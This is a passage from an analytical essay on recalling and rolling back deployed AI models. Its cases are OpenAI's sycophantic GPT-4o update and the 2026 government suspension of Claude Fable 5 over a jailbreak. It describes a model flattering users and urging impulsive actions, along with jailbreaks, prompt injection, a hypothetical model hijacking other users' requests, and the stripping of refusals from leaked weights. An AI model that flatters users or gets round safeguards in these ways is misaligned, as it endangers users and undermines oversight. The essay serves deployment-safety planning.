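In each row, about three failures are expected by the time the chance of seeing at least one reaches 95%. A small group therefore reduces the harm done after the flaw is discovered, while people work out what is wrong, but not the harm it takes to discover it.

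The three-day estimate also holds only if someone recognizes every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the developer needs six days. It needs much longer if the old version sometimes fails in the same way. The developer would need about a month with a 1% group, or about three days with a 10% group, to distinguish a rate of one failure in 10,000 sessions from a previous rate of one in 20,000 with reasonable confidence.

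Small groups also make automatic stop conditions less reliable. Suppose users normally mark 2% of answers as bad, and software halts the rollout whenever the hourly figure exceeds 3%. With 1,000 rated answers an hour, chance alone would halt a good update about twice a week, whereas with 10,000 an hour such false halts would almost never happen.

Harms that build over weeks are the hardest to catch. Suppose a new version makes one user in 1,000 emotionally dependent on it after a month of daily use. A first group of 10,000 people would contain no cases after three days and ten after a month, by which time the developer would normally have released the version to everyone. Enlarging the group wouldn't help, because the harm would still take a month to appear. The developer could instead leave a random 1% of users on the old version for several months and compare the two groups. It would have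 to decide in advance to measure dependence, because a count of failed sessions wouldn't detect it.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had to roll back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, even though the update had passed a trial with real users. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized that this behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

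The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The model's reinforcement learning used several reward signals to determine which answers to strengthen, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the memory feature may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

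Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and subjects such as suicide and health. The other automated tests looked good, and the small number of people who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI therefore launched it, and later called this the wrong decision.

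The live comparison was weak evidence because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well. OpenAI doesn't spell this out in its account. If it had rolled the model out more slowly and used these ratings to decide whether to stop, it would probably still have continued.

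Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. That is fair in hindsight, but a developer that cancelled every release a tester had a vague doubt about would release very little. A better rule would be to delay the release until someone has turned the doubt into a specific test. In this case, testers could have given the old and new versions the same bad business plans and counted how often each praised them.

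The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only about five days because the previous version was still usable and people had had little time to get used to the new one.

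OpenAI then promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial that users could opt into, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The trial may help with problems that volunteers notice, but volunteers are probably not the users most at risk from a chatbot's flattery.

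### Users who didn't want to let go

Removing GPT-4o was much harder than undoing one update. OpenAI first took it out of ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed this within 24 hours after paying customers protested. Some needed time to move creative work to another model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that some had become attached to it.

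On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and OpenAI said it had built some of what those users liked into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including a choice of friendlier tones. That share is still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company kept the model available to businesses and developers. The same page shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, so anyone who had switched to it from GPT-4o had to switch again within four weeks.

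OpenAI explained the retirement by low use, not safety, so the case doesn't show that a dangerous model left service, but it does show how a safety withdrawal could hurt users. A person who has talked to a model every day for a year may experience its removal as a loss, whatever the reason. Sycophancy probably strengthens users' attachment to a model, so delaying the withdrawal of a sycophantic model makes it more painful. Two weeks' notice and a similar replacement are reasonable ways to soften the loss when the danger is not urgent.

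### Fable 5 goes offline

Users received no notice before the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the government that his researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
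| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for all customers |
| June 26 | The government allows more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon had reported the jailbreak to Anthropic first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Jassy then mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted officials.

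The order required a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it blocked access for everyone.

Making the government's case, White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials also believed that Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, was more capable than anything else on the market, which made a flaw in its safeguards more serious. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the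 order if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the report.

Trust was already low. Weeks earlier, officials had learned that an organization they linked to China had access to Mythos, though Anthropic says it cut off that access when asked. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using Amazon's jailbreak, but the evidence was unclear and Anthropic says officials never raised it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

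There is a good argument for acting before all the facts are in, because a government can restore a model later but can't undo an attack on a bank. On June 12, nobody outside Amazon and Anthropic had had much time to study how far the technique reached, and the UK AI Security Institute had extended its own jailbreak of Fable 5 from single questions to longer tasks within days.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the standard for a recall. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It had said at launch that perfect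 resistance was probably impossible, and had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no company could release a new model.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called it ironic that a company that had spent months warning about its model's powers now argued that rival models could do the same. The two positions are compatible, since a very dangerous model can have a jailbreak that releases only harmless abilities. But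 the warnings made it harder for officials to take the claim about rival models on trust.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's first position was to do nothing, while a source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. An Anthropic source also says the company had 90 minutes to take the models down, whereas officials say they had spent hours trying to persuade it.

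The terms for restoring the models went beyond the new classifier. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. In the letter allowing Mythos 5's partial return, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence rules if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

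### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

The later evidence supports Anthropic's position on the jailbreak itself. The other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker who wanted what Amazon had obtained lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese company, and US export controls could not have forced that company to shut it down. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but any outside expert with Amazon's report could repeat them.

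A short suspension could still have been reasonable on the first day. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a jailbreak opens up far more than the first report shows, and that in this case each day online causes an average of $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $40 million a day, so a suspension that costs users $30 million a day is worth doing. If two days of testing then reduce the probability to 2%, the expected damage falls to $4 million a day and the suspension does more harm than good. An emergency suspension should therefore expire after a few days unless someone presents new evidence for extending it, whereas Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days.

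Restricting the system may be better than suspending it or doing nothing. Sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model, for example, might remove 90% of the danger and cost users $3 million a day. The total expected cost on the first day would then be $7 million, compared with $30 million for a suspension and $40 million for doing nothing. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could probably have widened that rule quickly.

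The government's restriction was poorly matched to the danger. The order's terms would have cut off a British hospital but not an American criminal. In practice both lost access, and so did the defenders on whose behalf security experts led by Alex Stamos protested, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

A narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere does not justify a recall. A recall becomes justified when four conditions hold together:

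1. The jailbreak gives attackers a dangerous ability that they can't easily get from other tools.
2. It works on many targets or through long tasks, so that an attacker can use it for a whole operation.
3. Attackers have it or will probably get it soon.
4. No repair or restriction can contain it in time.

The first three criteria resemble those CNAS wants the government to use to judge jailbreaks. The fourth keeps a recall as a last resort. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak failed at least the first two.

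### What has to exist beforehand

On June 12 Anthropic and the government were arguing about matters they could have settled months earlier. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was one of the first detailed accounts of what AI developers should prepare. It proposes four stages, adapted from how security teams handle break-ins: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The options range from blocking individual users, to limiting how often people can use a model or what it can do, to shutting it down completely.

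| What to prepare | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A safe earlier version | The previous GPT-4o | Older Claude models, which stayed available |
| A written trigger | None for sycophancy | None that both sides accepted |
| Authority to act | OpenAI decided alone | Critics disputed the government's legal power |
| Notice to customers | Little needed | None before the shutdown |
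| A fallback for critical uses | The previous version served everyone | Each customer had to find its own |

A trigger for rolling back or withdrawing a system should specify what evidence activates it and what the developer will do in response. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, the developer learns that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation. Automatic triggers are suited to failures that happen too fast for people to respond, and manual triggers to situations that the written list doesn't cover.

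Several people should have the authority to stop a system. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt production. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight, and the head of the security team shuts it down without waking the chief executive. They don't specify how a company should divide this authority, and they mostly assume that the developer wants to act. With Fable 5, however, the developer thought the danger was small, and the government disagreed.

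The government's legal authority for the order was also uncertain. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a person who sends Fable 5 a question never receives its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the rules don't treat ordinary finished programs as a release either, even though engineers can partly reconstruct their source code. A developer facing a doubtful order still has to obey it or risk penalties, so lawmakers should settle the question before the next emergency.

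Customers need to know in advance what will happen if a model is withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues propose notifying the most safety-critical customers first, such as developers of mental health services, then other businesses, then individuals. Each critical customer should agree on a fallback beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. Contracts should allow emergency shutdowns, because a guarantee of uninterrupted service would pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model. Steptoe similarly concludes that customers should not let anything critical depend on a single model.

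Organisations now come to depend on new models faster than they did when O'Brien and colleagues wrote. They mention two early models that companies withdrew for bad behaviour before many products relied on them. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days. Fable 5 also lasted about three days, but a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country were already using it.

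*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later combined these measures with continuous logging and monitoring, which are needed to detect that a trigger has been reached. In June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, a presidential executive order called for a voluntary scheme in which developers may show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The scheme could move some disputes to before release, when delay is less disruptive, as it was when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone depended on it. It doesn't settle who may recall a model already in service, or on what evidence.

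### When the earlier version is worse

A rollback brings back the old version's flaws. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, for example, prompt injections succeeded about 2.3 times as often against Fable 5 as against Fable 5.1. Suppose a company's agents run on Fable 5.1 and lose $40,000 a day to such attacks, and engineers find a new flaw that costs another $30,000 a day. If losses rise in proportion to the success rate, going back to Fable 5 would save $30,000 a day but add about $52,000 a day in prompt injection losses. The company should keep Fable 5.1 and restrict whatever the new flaw affects.

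A company might roll back an assistant that never reads web pages or email, since prompt injection poses little risk to it, but keep its browsing agent on the current version. The company could also return to an earlier system prompt or classifier without changing the model.

Old versions also get riskier while they sit unused, because attackers keep finding new methods and nobody updates the safeguards. A developer that counts on an earlier version should keep testing it against new attacks and confirm that it works with the current classifiers. It should also check whether the earlier version has the new flaw. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the model that hijacks requests, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has made this check.

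A fallback can also be more permissive than the model it replaces, as Opus 4.8 was with the behaviour described in Amazon's report. But Opus 4.8 lacked the stronger abilities that worried the government most, so it was still the safer choice if officials were right to fear a wider jailbreak.

### When the weights are public

None of these measures works once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework, since the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain a model once it has been published worldwide.

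The developer can still publish a repaired version and ask hosting companies to switch to it. How much this helps depends on the flaw. If the old version sometimes booked the wrong date and 95% of users switch, about 95% of the harm disappears. But if the old version helped people write attack code, the 5% who keep it will include nearly everyone who wanted that help, and the harm may hardly fall.

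A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to check the model first. It could offer the model only on its own servers for 90 days, while it can still roll back. At a million sessions a day, 90 days without a particular failure would suggest that it occurs less than once in 30 million sessions. But this covers only the model as the developer runs it. People who download the weights can remove the classifiers and train away the model's refusals, so the developer also needs to test what the model can do without safeguards, and publish the weights only if the results are acceptable.

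Stolen weights create the same problem for a company that never meant to publish them, and they can also harm other companies. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use it to write prompts that defeat the safeguards of a second company's model. The second company can't recall the leaked model, so it has to take its own model offline.
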